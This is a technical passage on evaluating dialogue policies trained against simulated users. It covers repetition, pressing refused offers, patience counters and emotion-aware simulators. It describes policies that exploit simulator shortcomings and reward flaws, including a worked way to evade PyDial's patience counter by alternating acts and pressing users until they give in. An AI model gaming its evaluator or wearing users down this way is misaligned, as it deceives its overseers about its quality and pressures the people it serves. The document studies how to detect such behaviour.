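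Callers sometimes asked TOOT to repeat its prompt after it rejected a turn. A rule that counts every repeated prompt as a fault would penalise a system for complying with such requests.

People also change their minds after a repeated question, but the reason for the change is ambiguous. Bohus and Rudnicky mention an earlier study of the Communicator travel systems in which many users altered their travel plans to get around the systems' weaknesses. If a simulator's designer interprets such a change as the user being persuaded to accept an offer, the simulated user will reward the policy for the system's failures.

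### What satisfaction ratings measure

Litman and colleagues say that the preference for explicit confirmation is consistent with performance functions from earlier evaluations of TOOT. These functions are regressions that predict a user's overall rating from task success and measures such as the number of turns. Walker and colleagues introduced the method, called PARADISE, in 1997.

This kind of regression cannot easily isolate users' annoyance at repeated questions, because repeated prompts tend to follow recognition errors, which also make the task more likely to fail. Bohus and Rudnicky's model of RoomLine predicts that task success falls from 90% to 52% as non-understandings rise from 10% to 30% of turns. A low rating after many repeated prompts could therefore reflect a failed booking. Ratings also vary by user group. Native speakers gave RoomLine an average of more than 4 out of 7,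 while non-native speakers gave it 2.67.

Unlike a single overall score, separate ratings for each exchange show where a conversation went wrong. In one such measure, Interaction Quality, an outside rater judges how the conversation is going at each exchange. Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues (2015) had three computer science students rate calls on a five-point scale while listening to the recordings. The students' agreement was moderate (κ = 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

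Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011) predicted listeners' ratings of calls to a bus information system from 52 automatically computed features. Averaged over the five rating classes, the model classified 61.6% of cases correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. Logs therefore contain a good deal of information about how a conversation seems to a listener. The overall accuracy does not show how much a second or third prompt lowers the rating. A listener may also be more tolerant than the caller who has to answer.

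The instructions for a rating scale can also determine in advance how much repetition lowers a rating. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had 40 annotators rate 6,800 conversations from 1 to 5. The instructions gave 5 to a system that meets the request completely and efficiently, 4 to one that meets it after extra turns, and 1 to one that fails to understand. A pointless question in an otherwise successful conversation should therefore lower the rating by about one point, however irritating a user might find it. Anyone who fits a simulated user to these labels, or trains a policy on them, also adopts that penalty.

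### When people leave

Laboratory studies are a poor source of data on hanging up. Bohus and Rudnicky, for example, paid participants according to how many tasks they completed, so callers who gave up earned less.

Sun and colleagues studied real Chinese online-shopping conversations, in which customers were free to leave. After the system failed to understand them, 64.3% of customers gave more information, 17.1% switched to a human agent and 9.7% quit.

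The best policy can depend on whether the designer counts a switch to a human as leaving. In the earlier example, where the user yields to a fifth of offers and the policy loses 20 points if the user leaves, pressing stops being worthwhile once more than 15% of users leave after each ask. The rate is below that threshold, at 9.7%, if only quitting counts as leaving, but rises to 26.8% if switching to a human also counts. However, these figures are for failures to understand, not for repeated questions or offers, and they do not separate a first failure from a third.

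Call centres have much more data on when people give up, but only while they wait for an agent. *Analysis of Customer Patience in a Bank Call Center* (Feigin, 2006) covers about 158,000 calls to a US bank during one week of August 2003. Most callers reach an agent before their patience runs out. If an agent answers after 40 seconds, all we know is that the caller was willing to wait at least 40 seconds. Survival analysis handles this by including each caller in the estimate only while that caller was still waiting.

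The same method works for repeated questions. In an invented example, 100 users hear a question for the second time. Ten leave, 50 give a usable answer and 40 hear the question a third time. Eight of those 40 then leave. The probability of leaving is 10% after the second time and 20% after the third, so the estimated chance that a user would leave if the system asked all three times is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The share of users who actually left, 18%, is lower because the 50 who answered never heard the question a third time.

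Feigin found that callers who heard an announcement about the expected wait were more patient overall than those who heard none. But after about two and a half minutes, callers who had been promised a wait of less than a minute were more likely to have given up than callers who had heard nothing. A system that announces "one last question" and then asks three more might provoke a similar reaction, though the bank data cannot establish that. Unlike a wait, a repeated question takes effort to answer and suggests that the system has not understood, so a patience curve measured in seconds on hold cannot simply be converted into one measured in repeated questions.

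Callers who had spent at least 100 seconds in the bank's automated menus were more patient in the queue than those who had spent less. Perhaps having spent that time made them reluctant to hang up, or perhaps patient people were more likely to get through a long menu. This second kind of selection would also affect data on repeated questions, because only people who put up with the first three asks hear a fourth. The measured hang-up rate could then stay level or fall from one ask to the next while each remaining user became more irritated.

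## Testing a trained policy for repetition

A policy's acts are easier to measure than people's patience, because the logs of its simulated conversations already record every act. The table lists four tests, from the one that takes the fewest resources to the one that takes the most.

| Test | What it is best at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the logs | Repetition, pressing and stalling with the training user | Whether success depends on them, and whether people mind |
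| Change one property of the simulated user | Success that depends on a patient or yielding user | Pointless turns that the user tolerates at every setting |
| Test on other simulated users | Habits fitted to one user's replies | Faults that all the simulated users tolerate |
| Test with people | Reactions that no simulator includes | Rare faults, and faults on goals left out of the test |

### Measuring the logs

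In this invented conversation, the user wants a table at an Italian restaurant in the centre at eight o'clock and will accept no other time. The only free table is at nine. The simulator ends the conversation after ten turns.

| Turn | System act | User's reply | Useful | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request(area) | The centre | Yes | |
| 2 | request(food) | Italian | Yes | |
| 3 | request(area) | The centre | | Yes |
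| 4 | request(time) | Eight | Yes | |
| 5 | offer(table at nine) | No | Yes | |
| 6 | offer(table at nine) | No | | Yes |
| 7 | offer(table at nine) | No | | Yes |
| 8 | request(parking) | Don't care | | |
| 9 | offer(table at nine) | No | | Yes |
| 10 | request(terrace) | Don't care | | |

T is the number of system acts, here one per turn. The indicator rₜ is 1 if the system has performed act t before and has had no reason since then to repeat it, and 0 otherwise. A doubtful recognition, a change in the user's goal or a user asking to hear the question again would be a reason. The second request(area) counts as a repeat because the user's clear answer in between gave the system no reason to ask again.

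The indicator oₜ is 1 if act t offers something the user has already refused, on the same terms and with the user's goal unchanged. The last useful turn, u, is the last one that gave either side something the task needs. If the user refuses nine o'clock, for example, the first refusal counts as useful because the system can then rule out that time.

- **Repeat share** = Σrₜ / T = 4/10, or 40%.
- **Longest run** = the largest k for which rₜ = rₜ₊₁ = … = rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ = 1. Here it is 2 (turns 6 and 7).
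- **Offers repeated after refusal** = Σoₜ = 3.
- **Turns after the last useful one** = T − u = 10 − 5 = 5.

The system asks about parking and the terrace once each, so these questions are not repeats, and only the last measure detects them. The parking question also interrupts the repeated offers, so the longest run is only 2.

Some published measures need less coding but catch less. *WeaSuL* (2021), a method for training dialogue policies, stops a simulated conversation when two consecutive utterances match by more than 80%. This rule detects a system that keeps repeating one sentence, but it would miss many of the reworded demands that Lewis and colleagues observed, and any system that alternates between two questions. The *Updated Parameterized & Annotated CMU Let's Go Database (LEGOv2)*, a collection of annotated telephone calls, has columns for the number and percentage of reprompts,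 but these do not distinguish needless questions from those that follow a recognition failure.

Success rate would not reveal the fault in the example. No policy could have found this user a table at eight, and a simulator that counts a correct "nothing available" as a failure would also fail a policy that gave that answer at turn 6. Mean length would barely change either, since if 5% of goals are impossible and the policy wastes four extra turns on each, the average conversation grows by 0.2 turns.

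Averages can hide faults in successful conversations too. Suppose two policies each complete 100 conversations, all successful, with a mean of six turns. The first always takes six turns and needlessly repeats one question. The second takes five turns in 90 conversations and 15 in the other ten, where it repeats a refused offer ten times until the user gives in. Both policies have the same share of repeats, 100 acts out of 600. But the longest run of repeats is 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second, so the worst conversations are worth reporting as well as the average.

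The right target for the repeat share is probably above zero. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that 33.3% of users' turns in the human conversations it analysed only repeated information they had already given. This figure is not a benchmark for a system, because it covers users' turns, some of which may answer a repeated question. A competent human agent or a handwritten policy on the same tasks would be a fairer comparison.

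### Changing one property of the simulated user

You can see from the logs that a policy repeats itself, but not whether its success depends on doing so. To find out, you can freeze the policy so that it stops learning, vary one setting of the simulated user, and plot the success rate against that setting. The goals and everything else about the user should stay the same.

A policy that repeats the same offer until the user accepts or leaves succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where p is the chance that the user accepts each offer and m is the number of refusals after which the user leaves. In the table, the user's patience (m) varies down each column, and the acceptance chance (p) varies across each row.

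| Refusals before the user leaves | p = 0.4 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 89% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 67% | 23% |
| 3 | 78% | 49% | 14% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 5% |

These curves slope quite gently, even though the policy does nothing but press. If the user always accepted the fifth offer, success would drop from 100% to zero when the user left after four refusals instead of five. How steeply success falls therefore depends on the user's rule for accepting offers as well as on the policy's flaw.

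The hang-up penalty needs a different test, because changing it does not alter what a frozen policy or its user does, and the success curve would be flat whatever the policy had learned. You have to retrain the policy at each penalty and plot offers repeated after refusal alongside success. With the earlier user, who accepts a fifth of offers and leaves after another fifth, the policy should stop pressing once the penalty exceeds 15 points. A policy that still presses at 20 has probably not finished learning, or has a state that does not record refusals.

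If a policy succeeds much less often when the simulated user is less patient, its success depends on the user's patience, but this does not prove that the policy wastes turns. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, varied a simulated customer's emotion, patience and speaking style. Lowering patience alone reduced the success rate on a single attempt from 58.3% to 48.1%. The paper attributes the fall to impatient customers leaving before they had given the agent the information it needed, which would hurt even an agent that asked only useful questions. The researchers chose the 20 tasks because persona affected them strongly, so the fall is likely to be smaller on other tasks.

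The size of the effect also depended on the other settings. With a calm customer who expressed themselves vaguely, lowering patience did not change the success rate, which stayed at 45.0%. Sweeping one property at a time is still the clearest way to start, but a second sweep from a different baseline helps check whether the effect holds under other settings.

In *RealWorldShop* (2026), 27–32% of impatient, sceptical or efficiency-minded simulated shoppers left early, compared with 12–19% of more tolerant ones. The study links abandonment more to agents failing to remember or act on what the shopper had said than to agents asking poor questions. Like *ECom-Bench*, it tested language-model agents and did not measure whether a policy had learned to repeat itself.

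Running a handwritten policy that never repeats itself through the same sweep can separate these explanations. If both curves fall together, the simulated user is leaving too early for any policy to finish. If only the trained policy's curve falls, reading its conversations from just below the drop should reveal why. When the two policies start from different success rates, dividing each curve by that policy's rate with the original user makes them easier to compare. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* similarly reports success relative to a collaborative user.

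Publishing results for a range of patience thresholds is better than publishing them for only one. *One Battle After Another* (2025), which measures how long language models can keep following a user's instructions, raised its patience threshold from 1 to 3. Conversations became about twice as long, and GPT-5's lead over Llama-4-Maverick grew from 5.01 to 11.90 turns. Similar results at every threshold do not guarantee that a policy avoids repetition, because a policy that asks every question exactly twice would pass a sweep in which the user leaves only after three identical questions in a row.

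### Training and testing across simulators

Cross-model evaluation changes the whole simulated user, whereas a sweep can vary only the properties its designer thought of. You train a policy on each of several simulators, preferably with several random seeds, and test every policy on every simulator. A policy that does well only on its own simulator has probably overfitted to that simulator's rules, as the Bigram policy did in the 2005 Communicator study.

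Keizer, Gašić and colleagues (2010), in *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, compared versions of an agenda-based simulated user that looked for hotels, bars and restaurants. Its program contained 23 random decision points, controlled by 27 parameters. At one decision point, the user either accepted a suitable offer and asked for details or changed its goal.

The comparison used three kinds of parameters:

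- **Hand-set**, chosen by the designers.
- **Data-fitted**, estimated from conversations between people and an earlier system. For each recorded system act, the researchers ran the simulator many times and kept the random decisions that reproduced the person's actual reply. The probability of an option was its share of the decisions kept at that point. They did this separately for two halves of the data, with 358 conversations each.
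- **Deterministic**, which always took the option the fitted version considered most likely. If 60% of people accepted a certain offer (an invented figure), this user would always accept it.

This gave four policies, one for each set of parameters, all trained with the same reward as in PyDial. Keizer and colleagues then tested the policies in 3,000 dialogues at each of 11 error rates from 0 to 50%.

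The policy trained on the hand-set user did best on that user, and the two data-fitted policies did best on the data-fitted users. The policy trained on the deterministic user was competitive on that user but significantly worse on the other versions, whose varied replies were absent from its training. Averaged across simulators, the data-fitted policy lost less reward than the deterministic one and about as much as the hand-set one.

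Comparing the simulators directly with the recordings would have favoured the wrong one, the deterministic user. It scored 47.4 out of 100 for matching people's replies turn by turn in held-out conversations, against 39.9 for the data-fitted user and 40.2 for the hand-set one. Always giving the most common reply predicts the next turn well, but a policy trained against such a user never encounters anything else people do.

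People supplied the recordings, but none took part in the policy comparison. Keizer and colleagues thought the data-fitted policies would probably do better with real users, but said only a trial could confirm this. They did not report repeated acts. All versions of the simulator ran the same program and differed only in their probabilities, so no test could include a reaction the program lacked.

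### Why simulators can agree on a bad policy

Suppose one policy keeps offering a refused table and another gives up after the first refusal. With PyDial's reward and no cost for a hang-up, their expected scores are:

| Simulated user | Keeps offering | Offers once |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 40% of offers, never leaves | 17.5 | 7 |
| Accepts 20% of offers, never leaves | 15 | 3 |
| Accepts 20% of first offers, leaves on hearing a refused offer again | 2.2 | 3 |

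The pressing policy ranks first by a wide margin with both of the first two simulated users, although they differ in how readily they accept. The results agree because both simulators assume that users never lose patience and leave, so they are not independent support for the ranking. Adding more simulators with the same assumption would not change it. The set needs at least one simulator that can leave in response to what the system did.

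The warning also applies to newer simulators. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language-model simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators used less accusatory language than people and more often changed approach politely. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement among simulators cannot replace testing with people.

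### Testing with people

Two studies from 2018 and 2019 tested the same policies on several simulators and then on people, so their results show how far cross-model evaluation can be trusted. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018), Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues compared PyDial's agenda-based simulator with a neural network trained on 1,609 restaurant conversations to write users' replies. They trained five policies on each simulator for 4,000 dialogues, then tested every policy on both simulators for 1,000 dialogues each.

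Policies trained on the neural user simulator succeeded 96.6% of the time with it and 94.0% with the agenda-based simulator. Policies trained on the agenda-based simulator succeeded 99.5% of the time with it but only 45.5% with the neural one. The researchers then recruited people online for 1,000 conversations, 250 with each of four policies, and asked them whether the conversation had succeeded.

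| Trained on | Chosen for doing best on | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Neural user | Neural user | 91.8% |
| Neural user | Agenda-based user | 93.4% |
| Agenda-based user | Neural user | 90.0% |
| Agenda-based user | Agenda-based user | 88.5% |

In both pairs, the policy chosen on the other simulator did better with people. This only weakly supports cross-model evaluation for choosing a policy, because with 250 conversations per policy the standard error of a difference is about 2.7 percentage points. The cross-model scores were also a poor measure of the size of the problem. The third policy in the table succeeded in 71.5% of its conversations with the neural user, but in 90.0% of those with people.

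Kreyssig and colleagues also found that longer training on one simulator can reduce success on another. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training dialogues, the policies trained on the neural user improved their success rate with that user from 95.4% to 96.6%, but their success rate with the agenda-based user fell from 97.3% to 94.0%, and it fell for all five seeds. The researchers suggest that the policies had learned to exploit shortcomings of the neural user, but do not identify the behaviour. The policy that performed best with people had been trained on 1,000 dialogues. Testing saved copies of a policy on a second simulator during training would show, without human testers, when the two success rates begin to diverge, and the repeat share could be plotted beside them.

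In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019), Shi, Qian and colleagues built six simulated users for finding and booking restaurants. Three followed an agenda, and three had learned their behaviour from recorded conversations. Some produced sentences from templates, some retrieved recorded sentences, and others generated new ones. The researchers trained one dialogue system with each simulated user, ran every system with every simulated user 200 times, and had 100 people try each system.

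| Trained on | Success on its own simulator | Average over all six | Solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Learned, end to end | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

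(People's answers of "partially solved" count as half.)

Ranking the six systems by success on their own simulators agrees with the human ranking on only 8 of the 15 pairs, about what guessing would achieve. Ranking them by average success across all six simulators agrees on 13. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is 0.07 for the first ranking and 0.73 for the second. It is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total. These figures are calculated from the published results, and some of the differences between systems are small relative to the 95% margins on the human scores, which are 5 to 7 percentage points.

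The systems trained on learned users often failed with agenda-based ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to users asking whether anything else is on offer, which the agenda-based users did by rule and the learned users rarely did. Cross-model evaluation could reveal this gap because some of the simulators asked that question. Shi and colleagues describe no simulated user that leaves in irritation, so their table could not have revealed a lack of practice with impatient people.

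People also rated the efficiency of conversations with the third and sixth systems in the table differently, at 4.46 and 3.41 out of 5, even though the conversations averaged almost the same number of turns, 9.48 and 9.44. Neither study counted repeated acts, so we don't know whether repetition contributed to the low rating.

A human test for repetition would therefore apply the four log measures to the human conversations as well, and ask participants whether the system asked or offered things needlessly. Task success is too coarse to measure repetition. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, when the automatic reward marked a conversation as a failure, people considered it successful 70.6% of the time. When the reward marked a conversation as a success, people considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of the time. The test would also need to check how any summary score treats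 a user who leaves. The satisfaction score in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) adds a point when the user stops, whether the user is contented or exasperated.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then testing the agents with people on a smaller set that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. Participants should not know which policy they are talking to. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compared two agents trained on different simulators in a double-blind study with 36 participants and 239 chats. It gave participants their instructions gradually so that they did not have to follow a rigid script.

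Choosing the goals takes as much care as choosing the participants. Kreyssig and colleagues gave people only achievable goals, which is reasonable for measuring success but leaves out the conversations in which a policy is most likely to stall. A test also needs enough conversations to catch rare loops. If a policy gets stuck in a loop in 2% of conversations, a test of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing no loop, and with 250 the chance falls below 1%.

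## Giving the simulated user patience and frustration

When a policy repeats itself because its simulated user will keep answering indefinitely, an obvious remedy is to give the user limited patience. Several simulators already have a rule for this. The details of the rule matter because any pointless act it doesn't cover still uses up only one turn.

### PyDial's patience counter

PyDial, the toolkit behind the benchmark of Casanueva and colleagues, has one of the simplest patience rules. In the CUED Dialogue Systems Group's *UserModel.py*, part of the toolkit's public code, the simulated user starts each conversation with a patience of 5 unless the designer sets another number. Patience falls by one when the system's act is empty, invalid or identical to its previous one. When patience reaches zero, the program clears the user's agenda and the user says goodbye.

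Suppose the system keeps sending request(area) and the user answers as long as it has patience:

| request(area) | Patience left | User's reply |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | The centre |
| Second | 4 | The centre |
| Third | 3 | The centre |
| Fourth | 2 | The centre |
| Fifth | 1 | The centre |
| Sixth | 0 | Goodbye |

The three questions about the area in the opening restaurant conversation would leave the user with a patience of 3, so the user would still accept the offer.

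If the system repeats an act because the user has just asked it to, the user's patience does not fall. The code sets patience to zero in one kind of loop, when the user and the system have each just asked the other to repeat and the system asks again.

The patience counter compares each act only with the one immediately before it. A policy that alternates request(area) with request(food) therefore never reduces the simulated user's patience, and the conversation runs to the turn limit. By default, lost patience never comes back, so five immediate repeats end the conversation even if they are spread across it. With the "old style" setting on, any valid act that differs from the previous one restores patience in full. The policy can then ask about the area five times, ask about food once, and start again.

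This is a reading of the code, and none of the studies discussed here reports a trained policy that gets round the counter in this way. Whether a policy would gain from doing so depends on what repetition earns. Take the earlier user who accepts each offer with probability 0.2, add PyDial's counter, and assume PyDial's reward and no turn limit. The calculated values are:

| Patience rule | Best way to press | Expected points |
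|---|---|---|
| None | Repeat the offer until the user accepts | 15 |
| Old style | Offer five times, insert another act, start again | 14.5 |
| Default | Offer five times, then put another act between offers | 13.4 |
| User leaves at the sixth offer, whatever comes in between | Offer five times and stop | 10.1 |

A policy that has found the gap scores only 1.6 points lower against the default counter than against a user with no patience limit.

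PyDial can also draw patience at random for each conversation, either from a range the designer gives or, with another setting, from between 2 and 10. The highest value in the second case is probably 9, because the random-number calls follow the conventions of NumPy, a Python library that excludes the upper limit. If every number from 2 to 9 is equally likely, an eighth of users leave at the third identical act, a seventh of those remaining leave at the fourth, and so on until the last ones leave at the tenth. The hang-up probability rises with each repeat, although each user has a fixed limit. Random patience doesn't stop a policy from alternating between questions, because even a user with a patience of 2 tolerates that.

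### A user whose emotions respond to events

Zhang, Yin and Li (2021) propose a more elaborate design in *Towards Emotion-Aware User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. They argue that existing simulators patiently answer every request, and so cannot penalise a policy for asking about something it already knows. They don't measure this, but their claim matches the published rules of most of the simulators described earlier, with PyDial's counter as a partial exception.

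Their simulated user books cinema tickets or taxis by following an agenda, and a second module tracks its emotions. Five kinds of event, called triggers, can change them:

- **Overlong dialogue:** the conversation has passed a length that the designer chose for the task.
- **Irrelevant response:** the system mentions slots that have nothing to do with the user's goal.
- **Relevant response:** any response that is not irrelevant.
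- **Repeated query:** the system asks for information the user has already given.
- **Initiative:** the system volunteers information the user wants.

The repeated-query rule covers the whole conversation, so alternating between two answered questions triggers it every time. But no trigger covers repeating an offer the user has already refused. Because the area is part of the user's goal, a third request(area) appears to count as both a repeated query and, under the definition of relevance, a relevant response. Whether it annoys the user on balance depends on the weights.

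At each turn t, the module calculates an emotional change v and adds it to the emotional state e:

vₜ = ((p · M₁) ∗ Tₜ) · M₂

eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + (p · M₃) ∗ vₜ − C ∗ eₜ₋₁

T has a 1 for each of the five triggers that has occurred and a 0 for each that hasn't. The user's personality is p, a list of five scores between 0 and 1. M₁ converts personality into sensitivity to each trigger, M₂ sets how much each trigger changes each of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), and M₃ adjusts those changes for personality. C is the share of each emotion that fades every turn, and ∗ multiplies two lists item by item.

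The program then scales the six emotions so that they add up to 1. If anger, disgust, fear and sadness together exceed 0.5, the user has a fixed probability of ending the conversation.

The paper does not report the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. A repeated question adds 0.2 to anger and 0.1 to disgust, a useful answer adds 0.4 to happiness, and every emotion fades by 10% a turn. Fear and sadness stay at zero. The table shows the emotion values before scaling.

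| Event | Anger | Disgust | Happiness | Surprise | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 30% |
| First repeated question | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 48% |
| Second repeated question | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 59% |
| Useful answer | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 45% |

The user may leave after the second repeated question, but a useful answer brings the negative share back below the threshold. When every emotion fades at the same rate, the negative share stays the same, so this user calms down only if something pleasant happens. For the user to calm down with time alone, anger would have to fade faster than happiness.

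Zhang and colleagues first set the weights by hand, then adjusted them after 15 volunteers had each held up to 50 conversations with a system and recorded their emotions at every turn. They acknowledge that this is too little data to model real emotional change fully.

They trained deep Q-networks with users who could leave and with users who could not. The results are averages over five runs, and the last two columns give repeated queries as a share of all triggers.

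| Task and user | Success, epoch 100 | Success, epoch 300 | Repeated queries, epoch 100 | Repeated queries, epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema, never leaves | 45.2% | 63.2% | 21.0% | 15.3% |
| Cinema, can leave | 42.5% | 59.0% | 19.3% | 14.6% |
| Taxi, never leaves | 3.1% | 33.2% | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| Taxi, can leave | 6.2% | 32.4% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

In cinema booking, repeated queries fell as a share of triggers during training whether or not the user could leave, and the final difference was only 0.7 percentage points. In taxi booking, there was almost no difference. These shares don't measure repeats per conversation, and users who leave early also change the mix of triggers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training with a user who can leave makes a policy repeat itself less. A clearer test would train one policy on each kind of user, then count how often each policy repeats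 itself with the same user.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a second personality for the simulated user. When users could not leave the conversation, the two personalities produced different emotions but identical success rates and triggers. The emotions did not affect the users' replies or the end of the conversation, so the policy had nothing to learn from them.

### Patience as a budget

A simulator can also give the user a limit and count every turn against it, rather than counting only repeats. *A Data-driven Approach to Estimate User Satisfaction in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2021) sets the limit to the number of slots plus the number of domains in the user's goal, where a domain is a topic such as restaurants or trains. People plausibly allow more time for a complicated booking than for a simple one.

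One of their simulated users penalizes turns that contain too much information. It penalizes each system act by one point, plus one for every slot the act mentions. The penalty does not depend on what came before, so the third request(area) receives the same two-point penalty as the first.

The budget can also run out when the system wastes nothing. A user who wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre and its phone number has four slots and one domain, which makes a budget of 5. If the system has to ask separately about area, food and price, the three questions cost 6, and the user leaves before hearing an offer. (This follows from the published formulas.)

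Li and colleagues first trained a deep Q-network with a simulated user who cared only about success and the number of turns. It succeeded in 87.9% of conversations with that user but only 11.1% with a user who disliked crowded turns. Retraining it with estimates of the new user's costs raised this to 40.5%. The new user also asked or answered only one question at a time, which contributed to the failures by making conversations more likely to reach the turn limit. The results don't separate the effect of this habit from that of impatience, and they don't include a count of repeated questions.

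Another user looked ahead and could leave with patience to spare. It estimated the cost of the remaining task as

(points spent so far / budget for the finished part) × budget for the remaining part × γ

γ is a scaling factor between 0 and 1, not the discount factor. If the whole task has a budget of 8 points and the system has used 4 on a part budgeted at 2, a user with γ at 0.5 expects the remaining part, budgeted at 6, to take another 6. Only 4 are left, so the user leaves. A wasted question affects this user more early on, when there is little finished work to offset it. The first policy succeeded with this user 7.6% of the time, and retraining raised that to 31.8%.

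### Learning emotions from conversations

A simulator can also learn to model emotion from data. In *EmoUS*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on conversations in which annotators had labelled the user's emotion. At each turn, the network predicts an emotion and then generates the user's dialogue acts and words.

No rule in EmoUS makes repetition annoying, so Lin and colleagues examined its reactions in 1,000 conversations with a policy trained on it. These are some of the simulated reactions:

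| What the system did | Neutral | Dissatisfied | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated back what the user had said | 86.0% | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Asked for information the user had just given | 79.2% | 11.1% | 9.7% |
| Ignored the user's request | 27.1% | 65.0% | 7.9% |
| Took identical actions two turns in a row | 28.6% | 65.9% | 5.5% |

EmoUS usually expresses dissatisfaction when the system loops, but it mostly stays neutral when the system asks for information it has just been given. One possible reason is that many loops also leave a request unanswered, as in the hotel conversation that Takanobu and colleagues printed. The missing answer would then cause the dissatisfaction, and the repetition might add little, but the EmoUS paper doesn't separate the two effects.

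EmoUS's input also includes only part of the dialogue history: the system's latest act and the user's acts from the previous three turns, but none of the system's earlier acts. EmoUS can therefore detect a repeated question only indirectly, when the user's recent acts already contain the same answer.

In conversations with EmoUS, policies trained on it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 45% for policies trained on an agenda-based user and 47% for those trained on GenTUS, an earlier neural simulator. In conversations with the agenda-based user, policies trained on EmoUS did about as well as those trained on the agenda-based user itself (62% against 63%). Training with an emotional user thus raised success rates somewhat, but Lin and colleagues did not report whether those policies repeated themselves less.

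The same research group then added the user's emotion to the reward. In *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2024) kept the usual one-point penalty per turn and subtracted 2 more points if the user was neutral, 4 more if the user was dissatisfied or abusive, and none if the user was satisfied. They used no positive emotion scores because a bonus for satisfaction could encourage needless turns. With a bonus of 2, every extra turn with a satisfied user would have earned a net point, making the reward much like the faulty one in Shimoyama and colleagues' experiment.

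The penalty for needless questions may still be small. If their simulator, a successor to EmoUS, reacted with the frequencies in the table, the policy would lose an average of 2.0 points for asking for information the user had just given, 1.8 for repeating that information back, and 3.2 for using an identical act two turns in a row. Success and failure were 120 points apart, so even a small gain in the chance of success would outweigh these differences.

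In a trial with people, this system succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 79.8% for a version without emotion, and its sentiment ratings were higher (4.15 against 3.85). The two versions differed in several ways, including how they recognised emotions and worded their replies, so the result does not isolate the effect of the reward. With the simulated user, adding emotion recognition and the new reward, but not the emotional wording, raised average sentiment only from 0.337 to 0.354, not a significant improvement.

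A later system, LUSTER, rewards each reply by comparing it with other possible replies. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate several replies at the same point in a conversation, and scored the simulated user's reaction to each as 1, 0 or −1. Each reply's reward is its score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation. If three of four replies repeat a question and leave the user dissatisfied, while the fourth makes an offer and leaves the user neutral, the offer gets a reward of 1.73 and each repeated question gets −0.58. But if all four replies repeat the question and get the same reaction, the program discards them, and the model learns nothing from the emotion reward on that turn.

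Feng and colleagues also trained LUSTER on task success. They report that emotional signals improved success and sentiment overall, and that the main differences in the human conversations were in repairing misunderstandings, asking for clarification and closing the conversation. Repetition is likely at these points, but a system that clarifies differently does not necessarily repeat fewer questions.

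### Impatient language-model users

Language models can express irritation much more naturally than a counter can, but a designer still has to supply the rules for triggering that irritation and for ending the conversation.

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, the user can become angry when the agent reports that it has failed or cannot do something, or when the agent has not completed the task after the user has supplied all the necessary information. Each such event makes an outburst more likely, and once angry, the user remains cynical for the rest of the conversation. Repeating a question is not itself a trigger, so the agent can ask for the area three times without provoking the user if the user still has other details to give. Once the user has given every necessary detail, any turn that leaves the task unfinished can provoke an outburst, even if the turn was useful.

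This simulated user threatens and insults the agent but doesn't leave. A tracker ensures that the user gives the agent all its information, and another module stops the user from ending the conversation while the agent still has something to do. The simulation ends in failure if the agent has not finished within 30 steps. This design tests whether agents can work with an angry customer, but not whether the customer would have left.

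The study tested five models on booking tasks from MultiWOZ and on τ-bench, a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks. The table shows their success rates with cooperative and impatient users.

| Model | MultiWOZ, cooperative | MultiWOZ, impatient | τ-bench, cooperative | τ-bench, impatient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6% | 26.7% | 12.0% | 8.8% |
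| Qwen3-235b | 77.8% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30b | 48.3% | 41.0% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 62.6% | 47.5% | 21.8% | 17.8% |

All five models apologised far more often to impatient users. The paper argues that the apologies used up steps and could provoke more anger, which led to more apologies. An impatient user can therefore make an agent repeat itself in a new way if the agent's usual response to anger doesn't advance the task.

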